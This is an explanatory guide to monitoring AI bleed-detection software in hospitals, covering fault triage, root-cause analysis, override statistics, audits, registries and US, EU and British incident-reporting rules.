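The hospital needs a way to sort reports as they arrive, and somebody on call for the urgent ones. Report 417, which reaches the safety team at 02:51, can wait until morning because it describes one possible false flag and two radiologists have already looked at the scan. A report that the software has stopped flagging bleeds needs immediate attention.

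### Sorting by harm and urgency

The harm recorded in a fault report is a poor guide to how urgent the fault is. Suppose one radiologist reports that the AI has flagged nothing since midnight, and another reports that it missed a bleed, which a colleague caught ten minutes later. Only the missed bleed endangered a known patient, but the lack of flags may mean a lost connection, which would affect every scan until somebody fixed it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, rates severity by scale, persistence and clinical impact, so a fault that affects many patients can rank high before it has hurt anyone.

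For the bleed detector, a hospital might use these levels. The time limits are examples.

| Level | Example | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Flags have stopped, or a patient has come to serious harm | Person on call | 30 minutes |
| Same day | Several similar reports since an update | Lead for AI monitoring | End of the day |
| Routine | Third false flag in a week on scans with no other finding | Lead, with a radiologist | Five working days |
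| Count only | One false flag of a known type | Nobody separately | Monthly review |

Whoever sorts the reports should search for similar ones before choosing a level. If report 417 were the first of its kind, it would only need to be counted. If the repeat scan at 08:00 shows a bleed, the report moves up to "same day" even though the software was right, because two radiologists will have missed a bleed in a patient on a blood thinner and may have missed others like it.

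### Finding the cause

The investigator first tries to reproduce the output by running the saved scan through the same software version with the same settings, on a test system that can't affect patients. If the same output appears, the investigator changes one thing at a time, such as the software version or the slice thickness, until the output changes. A language model may answer differently each time, so one run without the fault is weak evidence that the fault is absent. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, 20 runs have a 64% chance of showing it at least once, and the investigator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance.

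These reviews depend on data that the hospital may already have deleted. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two British hospital trusts. The platform kept its raw data for 30 days. The researchers extracted one trust's data too late, so they could not complete two of the three analyses planned for that trust. A hospital should keep its logs for at least as long as an investigation may take.

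Most faults have one of six causes:

| Cause | What gives it away | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient group | Errors occur in patients the tool isn't meant for | Change which scans go to the tool |
| Bad input | A complete or better scan gives the right output | Fix the scanning or the connection |
| Software update | The old version gives a different output | Recalibrate, or go back to the old version |
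| Poor display | The stored output is right, but the screen misled the clinician | Change the screen |
| Model error | The output is wrong on a good scan of a suitable patient | Tell the manufacturer, and add it to the known errors |
| Clinician error | Independent readers agree with the software | Feedback, training or more reading time |

Many complaints about AI concern problems other than wrong findings. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that runs AI models inside hospitals and lets clinicians rate each result. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians gave 140 negative ratings in 13 weeks. Of these, 41 concerned a missed finding and 33 a disputed measurement. The other 66 concerned unclear text, the wrong images or the wrong side of the body, slow results and other matters.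 The models also failed to run on 92 of 607 occasions in about six weeks, always because the study contained no images of the type they read, so retraining the models wouldn't have prevented these failures.

An update to another product can cause a fault even if the AI hasn't changed. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the final version of the Royal College of Radiologists' draft cited earlier, gives an example from breast screening. After a routine upgrade of the mammography system's software, the AI's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all studies. A new threshold for the upgraded images brought the rate back to normal. The 2025 draft described this as a retrospective evaluation, so the extra flags may never have reached patients. In another example, a hospital ran the same chest scans through the old and new versions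 of an AI tool that measures lung nodules. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to alter follow-up.

Often several causes combine, as with the child with a brain bleed who waited for hours because the triage tool was meant only for adults. An investigator who stopped at "wrong patient group" would have missed that staff didn't know the tool's limits and that the radiographer relied on it. The guidance now heads this case "hypothetical illustration", but one sentence still calls it an anonymised clinical example, so it is safer to use it for teaching than as evidence of a real event. The Royal College advises hospitals to get the vendor to confirm in writing which patients a tool suits. It cites a study in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices.

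### Choosing what to do

Warning the staff is the quickest response, and often the right one while the investigation continues. The warning should explain what to do differently, for example "the tool hasn't analysed any scans from scanner 2 since Monday, so check that list by hand". A general warning such as "take care with AI flags" is useless because radiologists can't tell from it which scans to check.

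Raising the threshold in response to staff complaints about false flags can also cause the AI to miss more bleeds. In the department with 1,000 scans and 50 bleeds, suppose a higher threshold raises specificity from 90% to 96% and lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80%. False flags fall from 95 to 38, and bleeds without a flag rise from five to ten. Everyone notices the drop in false flags within weeks, but the additional missed bleeds may go unnoticed for much longer. Before changing the threshold, the hospital should test the new setting on its own past scans and ask the manufacturer whether the product's instructions allow the change.

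Suspending the tool also carries a risk. Without triage, a scan with a bleed waits its ordinary turn in the queue, and staff who rely on the flags may not know that the tool is off. The hospital needs a replacement, such as a radiographer who phones the radiologist about suspicious scans, and a notice on the worklist. Sometimes the hospital can limit the suspension to one scanner or one group of patients.

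Before closing the case, the hospital should check that the fix worked. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system in which a detected problem leads to an engineering change, and a controlled experiment then measures its effect. A small hospital can't run an experiment for every fix, but it can rerun the cases that revealed the fault, along with some that the tool handled correctly before the fix.

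### Who does the work, and with what authority

The Royal College recommends that each department name one person to be responsible for monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director. The guidance also calls for help from clinical teams, medical physicists or engineers, digital safety leads and informatics staff. In the United States, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends a governance group that oversees each model from selection to retirement. Its members should be impartial, and the clinician who asks for a new tool should not sit on the group. This is a sensible precaution, since a doctor who has argued for a product may find it hard to recommend its removal.

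Neither document names anyone who may switch off a tool outside working hours. The hospital should give this power to a person on call and have the committee confirm or reverse the decision the next working day. To deal with faults effectively, the committee needs the authority to suspend a tool even if the department that uses it objects. It also needs access to the logs, a contractual right to answers from suppliers, and paid time for radiologists to review cases.

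The committee's most basic tool is a list of the AI products in use. British regulations have required such an inventory since October 2024 for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, which includes CT. The inventory must include the company, the brand name, the current version, the year of first installation and the year the current version came into use. Those five entries would not have helped the child, and the American list would have been more useful because it also includes the rules for sending scans to each product and the patients those rules exclude.

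The lead should put questions to the supplier before there is a fault to investigate. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The Royal College's list of questions runs to several pages, and these are among the most useful:

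- How do you investigate false flags and missed findings that customers report?
- Do you collect incidents from all your sites and tell the other customers?
- Do you check performance again after a software update or a change of scanner?
- How do you tell customers about updates?
- Where several suppliers are involved, who produces the monitoring data?

Many hospitals are at an early stage of this work. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects had not reached routine use. Larger centres do more. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice. Luis and colleagues describe its monitoring as a mixture of daily, weekly and annual checks.

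### Reading trends in override data

Some faults become visible only when many cases are reviewed together. The Royal College suggests tracking how often clinicians and the AI disagree. If the rate rose from 3% to 8% between two audits, for example, it would review the affected cases and monitor the tool more closely until someone found the reason. How concerning the rise is depends on the number of cases. An increase from three disagreements to eight in audits of 100 cases each could easily be chance, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for an increase from 30 to 80 in audits of 1,000 cases each.

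A control chart makes this judgment routine by drawing a limit that ordinary variation will rarely cross. Take a tool whose flags are right much more often than the bleed detector's. Ten radiologists each see 200 of its flags a month, and each normally rejects 20, or 10%. If n is the number of flags and p the usual share of rejections, the upper limit at three standard deviations is:

upper limit = np + 3 × √[np(1 − p)] = 20 + 3 × √18 ≈ 33

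A radiologist whose habits haven't changed will reach 33 rejections in about one month out of 340. With ten radiologists, that means a false alarm about every three years, which is tolerable.

Suppose one radiologist rejects 60 flags while the other nine stay near 20. The software is the same for everyone, so the explanation probably lies with the reader or the cases. This radiologist may need training, or may read most of the scans from the neurosurgery ward, where scars from operations cause false flags. This radiologist may also be right, and the other nine may accept too many flags. The committee can check by giving a sample of the 60 scans to a colleague who doesn't know what the AI or the first reader decided. If all ten radiologists reject 60 flags in the month after an update, the update is the most likely cause.

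The hospital needs a chart for the whole department as well as one for each radiologist, because a smaller change that affects everyone may not show up on the individual charts. If ten radiologists each reject 26 flags, they all stay below the individual limit of 33. But the department has rejected 260 flags instead of the usual 200, which is above its limit of about 240.

A fall in rejections also deserves attention. The lower limit in this example is about seven, so a radiologist who rejects only three flags may have stopped checking them. Luis and colleagues looked for this in a simulation where eight readers, four at each of two trusts, accepted or rejected AI results on 180 chest X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust. At the other, their model implies that it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last, although no single reader crossed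 a control limit. The readers may have become too trusting or learned when the AI was reliable. The study couldn't distinguish the two because nobody had established the correct answers. Several of the authors work for the company that makes the platform.

A change in hospital policy can cause a sudden rise in overrides even when neither the reader nor the software has changed. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 pop-up alerts at Mayo Clinic and found that 11 of them produced nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11 warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection, and its overrides rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Only by talking to the people who used the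 alert did the team learn that the rise coincided with the end of the hospital's universal masking policy for COVID-19.

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to test separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has worsened. If a hospital becomes a trauma centre, for example, its scans will show more bleeds and the software will flag more of them, possibly as accurately as before. Both professional colleges treat override rates as a way to find failing tools and users who need help. If managers use charts of these rates to punish people, radiologists can easily stay within the limits by accepting flags they doubt.

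### Broken alerts and angry comments

Override comments can reveal a fault that has existed since the first day, which a control chart can't do because the rate it tracks never changes. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied what clinicians typed when they overrode alerts at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, between May 2015 and March 2017. The idea came from a student who noticed how annoyed some of the comments sounded.

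During that time, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them had drawn ten or more comments. A reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments for each of the 120 and checked the complaints against patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer then checked the conclusions. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as working but in need of improvement, together 27% of the 282. The true share could be higher, since nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But a single alert that contradicted a rule's logic was enough to class the rule as broken, so some of the 62 may have worked nearly all the time.

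The comments often pointed to the cause. One alert was supposed to warn that a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Clinicians wrote that the potassium was normal. The alert was also firing when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood cells had burst) instead of a number. After the repair, the number of alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another alert recommended a beta blocker to patients who already took one, carvedilol, because the drug list classed it as an "alpha/beta blocker".

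Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing which rules to investigate first. A random selection of 20 of the 120 rules would include 12 or 13 with a fault. The 20 rules with the highest rate of comments included only eight. Sorting by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation found 16, and a simple text classifier trained on labelled comments found 17. The hospital decided that the classifier wasn't worth the extra work. Its alert team gets a daily email with every override comment from the previous 24 hours, with the irritated ones highlighted.

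The study concerned alerts that run on fixed rules, and only part of the method carries over to AI that learns from data. Reviewers can check a complaint about the input, such as an outdated blood test, just as easily. But they can't compare a bleed detector's flag with a written rule, so a comment such as "no bleed here!!!" only shows that someone needs to recheck the scan. The method also depends on clinicians writing meaningful comments. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reported that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals entered free text for less than 0.5% of overridden alerts. Of those entries, 68% were meaningless characters such as "CCCC", so only about one override in 1,000 had a usable comment.

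### What override data leave out

Clinicians don't choose at random which outputs to comment on. The Montreal ratings were 78% positive but covered only 15% of the results. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so the agreement rate is a biased estimate of accuracy. Override data also omit the findings that both the clinician and the AI missed, as described earlier.

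When a clinician and an AI disagree, the clinician isn't always right. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared routine radiology reports and an AI with a separate reference standard on 495 scans, 197 of which showed bleeding. The reports missed 16 of the 197 and the AI missed eight, so the AI must have flagged at least eight bleeds that the reports missed. A hospital that treated its own reports as the truth would have counted those correct flags as false alarms. The reports had fewer false positives, with 11 against the AI's 46.

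Clinicians also act on predictions, which can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a sepsis score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become critically ill without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records show that only ten of the flagged patients became critically ill, so the score seems to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%. If the committee raised the threshold for that reason, some patients would miss early treatment that would have protected them. The same can happen after an override. Suppose the man who fell has a thin bleed that stays small because his doctors held the next dose of apixaban. He may recover without symptoms, and without the repeat scan, the hospital would record the rejected flag as a false alarm.

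These errors become more serious if the manufacturer uses override data to retrain the software. *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a commentary by Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026), calls periodic updating or retraining essential as patients and equipment change, and Kadoury and colleagues note that clinicians' corrections to outlines drawn by the AI can serve as training data. But a rejected flag records a radiologist's opinion, which can be wrong. In the department with 1,000 scans, the radiologist rejects 88 flags, and two of them are real bleeds. Both would probably be thin bleeds in places where radiologists also struggle. Software trained on many such labels could learn to ignore the bleeds that radiologists most need help with. Before anyone uses rejected flags for training, independent readers should label the scans again, with help from later scans where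 these exist.

### Random audits, follow-up and shadow running

To find what both the doctor and the AI missed, a hospital has to check cases that nobody has questioned. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has cleared without a radiologist. The same method works for scans that a radiologist and the AI have both cleared, as long as the auditor doesn't know their conclusions.

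Random audits are good at finding common errors but often miss rare ones. The Geneva residents and their software both missed six bleeds in 2,153 scans. A random sample of 300 such scans would contain fewer than one of these on average, and reading it would take 15 hours at three minutes a scan. If an audit of 300 scans finds no missed bleeds, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of scans checked). The hospital can improve its chances of finding missed bleeds by taking more of the sample from high-risk patients, such as older people on blood thinners, provided it allows for this when it calculates the overall rate.

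Following up patients costs less per error found than a random audit. Once a month, the hospital can search for patients whose head scan was clear but who had a bleed on another scan within two weeks. A radiologist then checks whether the bleed was visible on the first scan, because some of these patients will have fallen again after it. The search misses patients who went to a different hospital or died at home, and it finds few small bleeds that healed without treatment, so the hospital still needs the random audit.

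In shadow running, also called silent mode, the software analyses real patients' scans but clinicians don't see the results. Their decisions and the patients' outcomes are then free of the AI's influence, which avoids the problem with the sepsis score. The Royal College describes a shadow audit of a tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and it defines an "enhanced detection rate":

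enhanced detection rate = extra cases found only by the AI ÷ all confirmed cases

If a department confirms 50 cases, and the AI flagged two of them that the radiologists had missed, the rate is 4%. In the larger version of the audit, as in the Stockholm study, nobody rechecks cases that the AI and the radiologist both called negative. Reviewing a random sample of those cases would address this weakness.

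Shadow running is also useful after a tool goes live. A hospital can run a new version silently beside the old one and compare their outputs before switching, which would have exposed the change in the lung nodule tool. On the Montreal platform, a model goes back to silent testing if its performance for some group of patients falls below its limits, and if the problem persists, the hospital returns to the earlier version. Silent testing can't show how clinicians will respond to the output, so the hospital still needs to watch the override data once clinicians can see the results.

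### Pooling data between hospitals

One hospital may see too few cases to recognise a fault. Three odd flags in a week at one site might be chance, but similar clusters at 50 sites would not be. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, to help detect such patterns across sites. In June 2026 it included 26 health systems with 171 facilities, according to AuntMinnie's conference report *SIIM*.

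According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, participating hospitals send the registry the AI's results, technical details of the scan, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report. The only protected health information required is the date of the scan. Each hospital can see how often its AI and radiologists agree, and compare that rate with the national figure and with similar hospitals. The listed fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and sites, and new participants pay a one-time registration fee of $500.

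To measure agreement, the registry uses a language model to classify each radiologist's report as positive or negative for a finding such as a bleed in the head. The college calls these classifications "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models make mistakes. Reports like the one on the man who fell would be hard to classify, because the radiologist saw no definite bleed but couldn't rule out a thin one. If the model classifies such a report as negative, the registry will record a disagreement with the flag but not the radiologist's doubt.

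National comparison also won't reveal an error that a product makes everywhere, because each hospital's figures will look normal beside the others. The registry compares the AI with radiologists' reports, so it doesn't detect bleeds that both missed. The college is working on better reference standards that draw on electronic health records, which could eventually show whether a patient with a clear scan came back with a bleed.

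Hospitals can also compare their findings directly. The Royal College keeps a registry of which British hospitals use which AI tools, and encourages departments to use it to find others with the same product. For report 417, the lead could phone two of those departments and ask whether their radiologists also keep getting flags on scans with a bright falx.

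## What manufacturers and regulators do with a report

The manufacturer of the bleed detector receives the technical extract of report 417 at 02:51, when the hospital receives the full report. Under American rules, the extract is a complaint. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in a device already on sale, for example in its reliability, safety or performance. A radiologist who criticizes the detector's flags on the falx to a sales representative has also made a complaint. It is less clear how to treat an override log. A rejected flag shows that a radiologist disagreed but doesn't allege a deficiency, so a company could receive thousands of rejections a month without logging one complaint.

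### From complaint to decision

*Control of records*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer that investigates a complaint to record the device and its identifiers, the date, the details, any correction, any reply, and the complainant's name, address and phone number. The hospital's safety team can act as the complainant, which keeps the radiologist's name out of the file.

A manufacturer that has already investigated a similar complaint doesn't have to investigate again, as long as it records why. This is sensible for a cracked casing, but AI errors that look alike can have different causes. False flags on the falx, for example, may have come from thickened membrane last year and from a new scanner with slightly brighter images this year. Before the manufacturer closes report 417 as a known problem, it should check whether such flags have become more frequent, and whether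 they cluster in one software version or one make of scanner.

The company's engineer can check things that the hospital's investigator can't. The engineer may be able to see which part of the scan raised the score, which the software doesn't show the radiologist, and can search the complaints from every other customer.

The company then decides whether it must tell the regulator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a report when information from any source reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

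It is often unclear whether a wrong output is a malfunction. American rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and a detector with a stated specificity of 94% will flag about six in every 100 normal scans even when it works as intended. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient does not have the disease, that one case cannot show whether the software failed. If the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated. In the Danish hospital described earlier, where specificity was 74% instead of 94%, the shortfall might count as a malfunction, but no report about a single scan could have shown it.

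The second half of the test also leaves room for argument. A company can say that a false flag is unlikely to injure anyone seriously because a radiologist reads every scan. That argument is much weaker if the software stops flagging altogether. The company makes this judgment about its own product, and reporting takes time and may hurt its reputation. But under the regulation, a report isn't an admission that the device caused harm, so a cautious company has good reason to report doubtful cases. Once it reports, it has to investigate the event, ask the hospital for missing facts, and explain why it couldn't get any that are still missing.

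### How a fix reaches other hospitals

The manufacturer can warn users, change a setting or change the model. In the United States, a company that corrects a product to reduce a risk to health must generally tell FDA within ten working days of starting the correction. FDA may class a correction, such as a software patch, as a recall even if the product never leaves the hospital. In Europe the equivalent is a field safety corrective action, and the manufacturer must send affected customers a field safety notice that explains the problem and what to do.

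Many complaints never lead to such a notice. If the company decides that the flags on the falx fall within its published error rate, it has no general duty to tell its other customers about report 417. Fifty hospitals may then each discover the same weakness on their own. A hospital that wants to hear about other customers' complaints needs a contract that requires the company to share them.

Changing the model usually takes longest. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally needs FDA's clearance before releasing it. A predetermined change control plan avoids that wait. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, their risks and how it will test each one, and FDA reviews the plan together with the product. The manufacturer then needs no new application to release a change that fits the plan and passes its tests. The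 plan can't cover a new purpose, such as detecting strokes.

The tests in the plan matter more than the permission to retrain. Suppose the plan lets the company retrain the detector as long as it still catches at least 90% of the 400 bleeds in a test set. The old version catches 372 (93%). After retraining on hundreds of scans of thickened membrane, the new version catches 364 (91%) and passes. But 20 of the 400 bleeds lie along the falx, and the new version catches only six of those, down from 14. In responding to the complaint about false flags, the company has made the software miss more of the bleeds that radiologists also miss. A separate minimum for bleeds along the falx would have stopped the release.

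An update to a product that runs on the manufacturer's servers can reach every customer overnight. If the product runs on hospitals' own computers, each hospital's IT department installs the update when it has time, so several versions may be in use for months. The release note should give the version number, the reason for the change and the results for the scans that prompted it.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. If the manufacturer set out a change in advance and the outside assessor reviewed it at the start, the change doesn't count as a "substantial modification" that needs a fresh assessment under the Act. European device law has its own test for significant changes, so the manufacturer still has to check each change against both laws.

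### Who must report, and by when

The table shows the longest a manufacturer may take to report. Within those limits, European and British manufacturers must report immediately once they see a reasonable possibility that the device was involved. The five-day limit in the American rows comes from *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*, in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Rule | Who | What | To whom | Deadline |
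|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 21 CFR Part 803 | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| | Manufacturer | Reportable event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or a kind FDA has asked for in writing | FDA | 5 work days |
| | Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
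| | Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| | Hospital | Summary of the year's reports | FDA | 1 January |
| US, MedWatch | Clinicians and patients; hospitals for malfunctions | Any suspected problem with a device | FDA | Voluntary |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer | Serious threat to public health | National authority | 2 days |
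| | Manufacturer | Death, or an unexpected serious decline in health | National authority | 10 days |
| | Manufacturer | Any other serious incident | National authority | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Serious incident | Manufacturer first, then importer or distributor and national authority | Immediately, from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Manufacturer | No single report, but a system for monitoring the product in use | Own records | Continuous; see below for the start date |
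| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Manufacturer | For medical devices, only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | National authority | 15 days; see below for the start date |
| Great Britain, post-market rules | Manufacturer | The same three groups as under Article 87 | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Britain, Yellow Card | Clinicians and patients | Any suspected problem with a device | MHRA | Voluntary |

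American hospitals have no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, even if it could kill a patient if it happened again. The FDA notes this and invites hospitals to report such malfunctions voluntarily. Doctors' offices do not have the reporting duties that hospitals have.

The hospital's ten days also start earlier than many administrators may assume. Under *21 CFR Part 803*, a hospital "becomes aware" of an event when medical staff who work for it, or are formally affiliated with it, learn of the event. If the night radiologist learns of a reportable death and tells the safety team a week later, half the reporting time has passed.

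EU device law requires member states to encourage reports from health professionals and patients, but it doesn't impose a general reporting duty on hospitals. National law may go further, as it does in Germany. Manufacturers must also report a significant increase in incidents that are not serious in themselves, which in principle covers a sudden rise in false flags.

Britain's current rules for manufacturers took effect on 16 June 2025 and cover England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The Yellow Card scheme, originally for side effects of medicines, now also takes reports about devices, including software. Anyone can use it, but health workers in Scotland and Northern Ireland send device reports to their own national centres.

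The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, changed some of the AI Act's start dates. The amended Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 26, have separate dates, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, those sections apply from 2 August 2028, as the law firms Taylor Wessing and Cuatrecasas both explain.

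Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the date they start to apply. But they bind only manufacturers of high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a medical device high-risk is in the first section of Chapter III. On the most natural reading, the two articles therefore require nothing of the bleed detector's manufacturer until August 2028.

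Even then, Article 73 will add little for medical devices, because reports of death and injury will still be made under device law. Article 26 will change more, because a hospital will have to monitor the tool according to its instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, it must tell the manufacturer and the authority and suspend the tool. A hospital that uses a triage tool therefore needs a replacement ready beforehand.

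Some of these duties may still be reduced. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties it may limit where device law already gives equal protection. Guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due a month later. The amendments also clarify the grace period for older products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act generally applies to a product that was on sale before its start date only if the design later changes significantly, so a hospital may run two similar detectors with different duties.

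### Four endings for the man who fell

| What happened | American hospital | American manufacturer | EU or British manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag was false and the repeat scan is clear | No duty; may use MedWatch | Logs a complaint, usually no report | Logs a complaint and counts it in its trends |
| The flag was right, two radiologists missed the bleed, and the repeat scan finds it in time | No duty to report the device; reviews the missed bleed internally | Usually no report, unless the screen misled the readers | The same |
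| The software had crashed and flagged nothing, but the radiologist finds the bleed in time | No duty; may use MedWatch | Probably reports a malfunction within 30 calendar days | Probably reports a serious incident within 15 days |
| He dies, and the software may have contributed | Tells FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days | Reports within 30 calendar days | Reports within 10 days |

The second and third rows both describe near misses, but only the third is clearly a problem with the device. European and British rules count an incident as serious if it might have led to death or serious harm, so the crash qualifies even though the patient was unharmed. American rules also cover the crash under the malfunction test, but only if the manufacturer hears about it, and the hospital doesn't have to tell the manufacturer.

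For the last row, suppose the man dies and a hospital doctor realises on Monday 1 March 2027 that the software analysed his scan without flagging the bleed. An American hospital would have until Monday 15 March to report the death. If the manufacturer first heard of the death on 15 March, it would have until 14 April. A manufacturer in the EU or Britain that heard on 1 March would have until 11 March. The extract of report 417 wouldn't have triggered any of these deadlines, because it recorded the harm as not yet known, but the update reporting the death would.

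The case is hardest when the flag was right, the radiologist rejected it, and the man died of the bleed. The hospital may still have to report the death, because American rules count user error and poor labelling among the ways a device can contribute to a death, and European rules count use errors that stem from a product's design. The software gave no location, and it had produced two other flags that week on scans where the radiologist found nothing else. Either fact could have made the radiologist quicker to dismiss a correct warning. If a qualified doctor reviews the case and reasonably concludes that the device played no part, an American hospital doesn't have to report it. If the answer is unclear, it should report the death, because the threshold is that the device "may have" contributed.

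### What the American database shows

FDA has long published device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 it announced that AEMS, a single system for all the products it regulates, would replace MAUDE by the end of May and publish reports in real time. The existing studies of AI all use MAUDE data, and a better search page won't fix most of the problems they found.

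Babic and colleagues started from the roughly 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised by August 2024. Their final dataset had 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes from laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. The four largest product categories in the paper's table make up only 82% of the reports, so its claim that fewer than five devices account for over 98% can't be right.

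A large number of reports may show that a company is careful. Babic and colleagues suggest this for the two products with the most reports in their study. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* makes the same point about HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. HeartFlow reviews its own results and reports possible missed disease to FDA. In one 2019 case, a patient with a negative result later had serious chest pain and needed urgent investigation. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software, but the database still lists the event as an injury.

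The labels are unreliable in other ways. The 943 reports include two deaths, both among users of the glucose meter, and neither report lists the device as the cause. Another product, which relays heart monitor alarms to staff, has only two reports. Both are classed as malfunctions, but in each case the product failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone if it happened again.

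The reports also lack facts an investigator would need first. All 943 omit the location of the event, 32% omit the date (22% for medical devices in general) and 30% omit the reporter's occupation (13% for devices in general). Location matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because the same software can perform well in one hospital and badly in another.

Few reports concern the algorithm itself. An earlier analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, from 2015 to October 2021, attributed only 25 (9%) to errors in the algorithm. Most of the 266 described trouble with getting data into the device, and 184 involved a single model of mammography machine, often with mechanical faults. Only 7% of reports described problems with how people used the devices, but more than half of those involved harm, compared with 13% of reports of device problems. Handley and colleagues reviewed 429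 reports in 2024 and judged that about a quarter might involve the AI, while another third contained too little information to tell. "Might involve" is a looser test than the earlier one, which probably explains part of the difference between 9% and a quarter.

Few reports concern the stand-alone products that radiologists use. Hardian Health searched for reports and recalls in ten categories of software, covering 244 authorised devices, and found none. Of those devices, 83 are triage and notification software like the bleed detector. However, Babic and colleagues' table lists two reports under the same category code, one of a malfunction and one of an injury. Two is still very few for a whole class of products, given that a single bleed detector made 154 errors on 2,153 scans in the Geneva study.

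Recalls are no better as a check on the reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and matched them with MAUDE and with safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 826 of the devices, but manufacturers had recalled 22 of these, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study.

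In a study of 950 AI devices summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. The first year with a new tool is therefore a good time to watch it most closely and to report problems that might seem too minor later.

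### Why a caught error leaves no report

In the department with 1,000 scans, the radiologist rejects 86 false flags and probably finds most of the five bleeds that the software missed. Under American rules, the hospital doesn't have to report any of these corrected errors, because nobody died or suffered a serious injury. The radiologist could use MedWatch, but it takes time and nobody expects it for an error already corrected. The manufacturer would have to consider each error it knew about, but it doesn't know about most of them. If it did, it could answer that errors like these are expected from its published accuracy figures.

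Each of these decisions is reasonable on its own, but together they remove nearly all the evidence. As a result, software looks safer when clinicians are better at catching its errors. Babic and colleagues describe the extreme case, a triage product so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Nobody treats uselessness as a malfunction, so nobody reports it, and the database shows no problems with the product.

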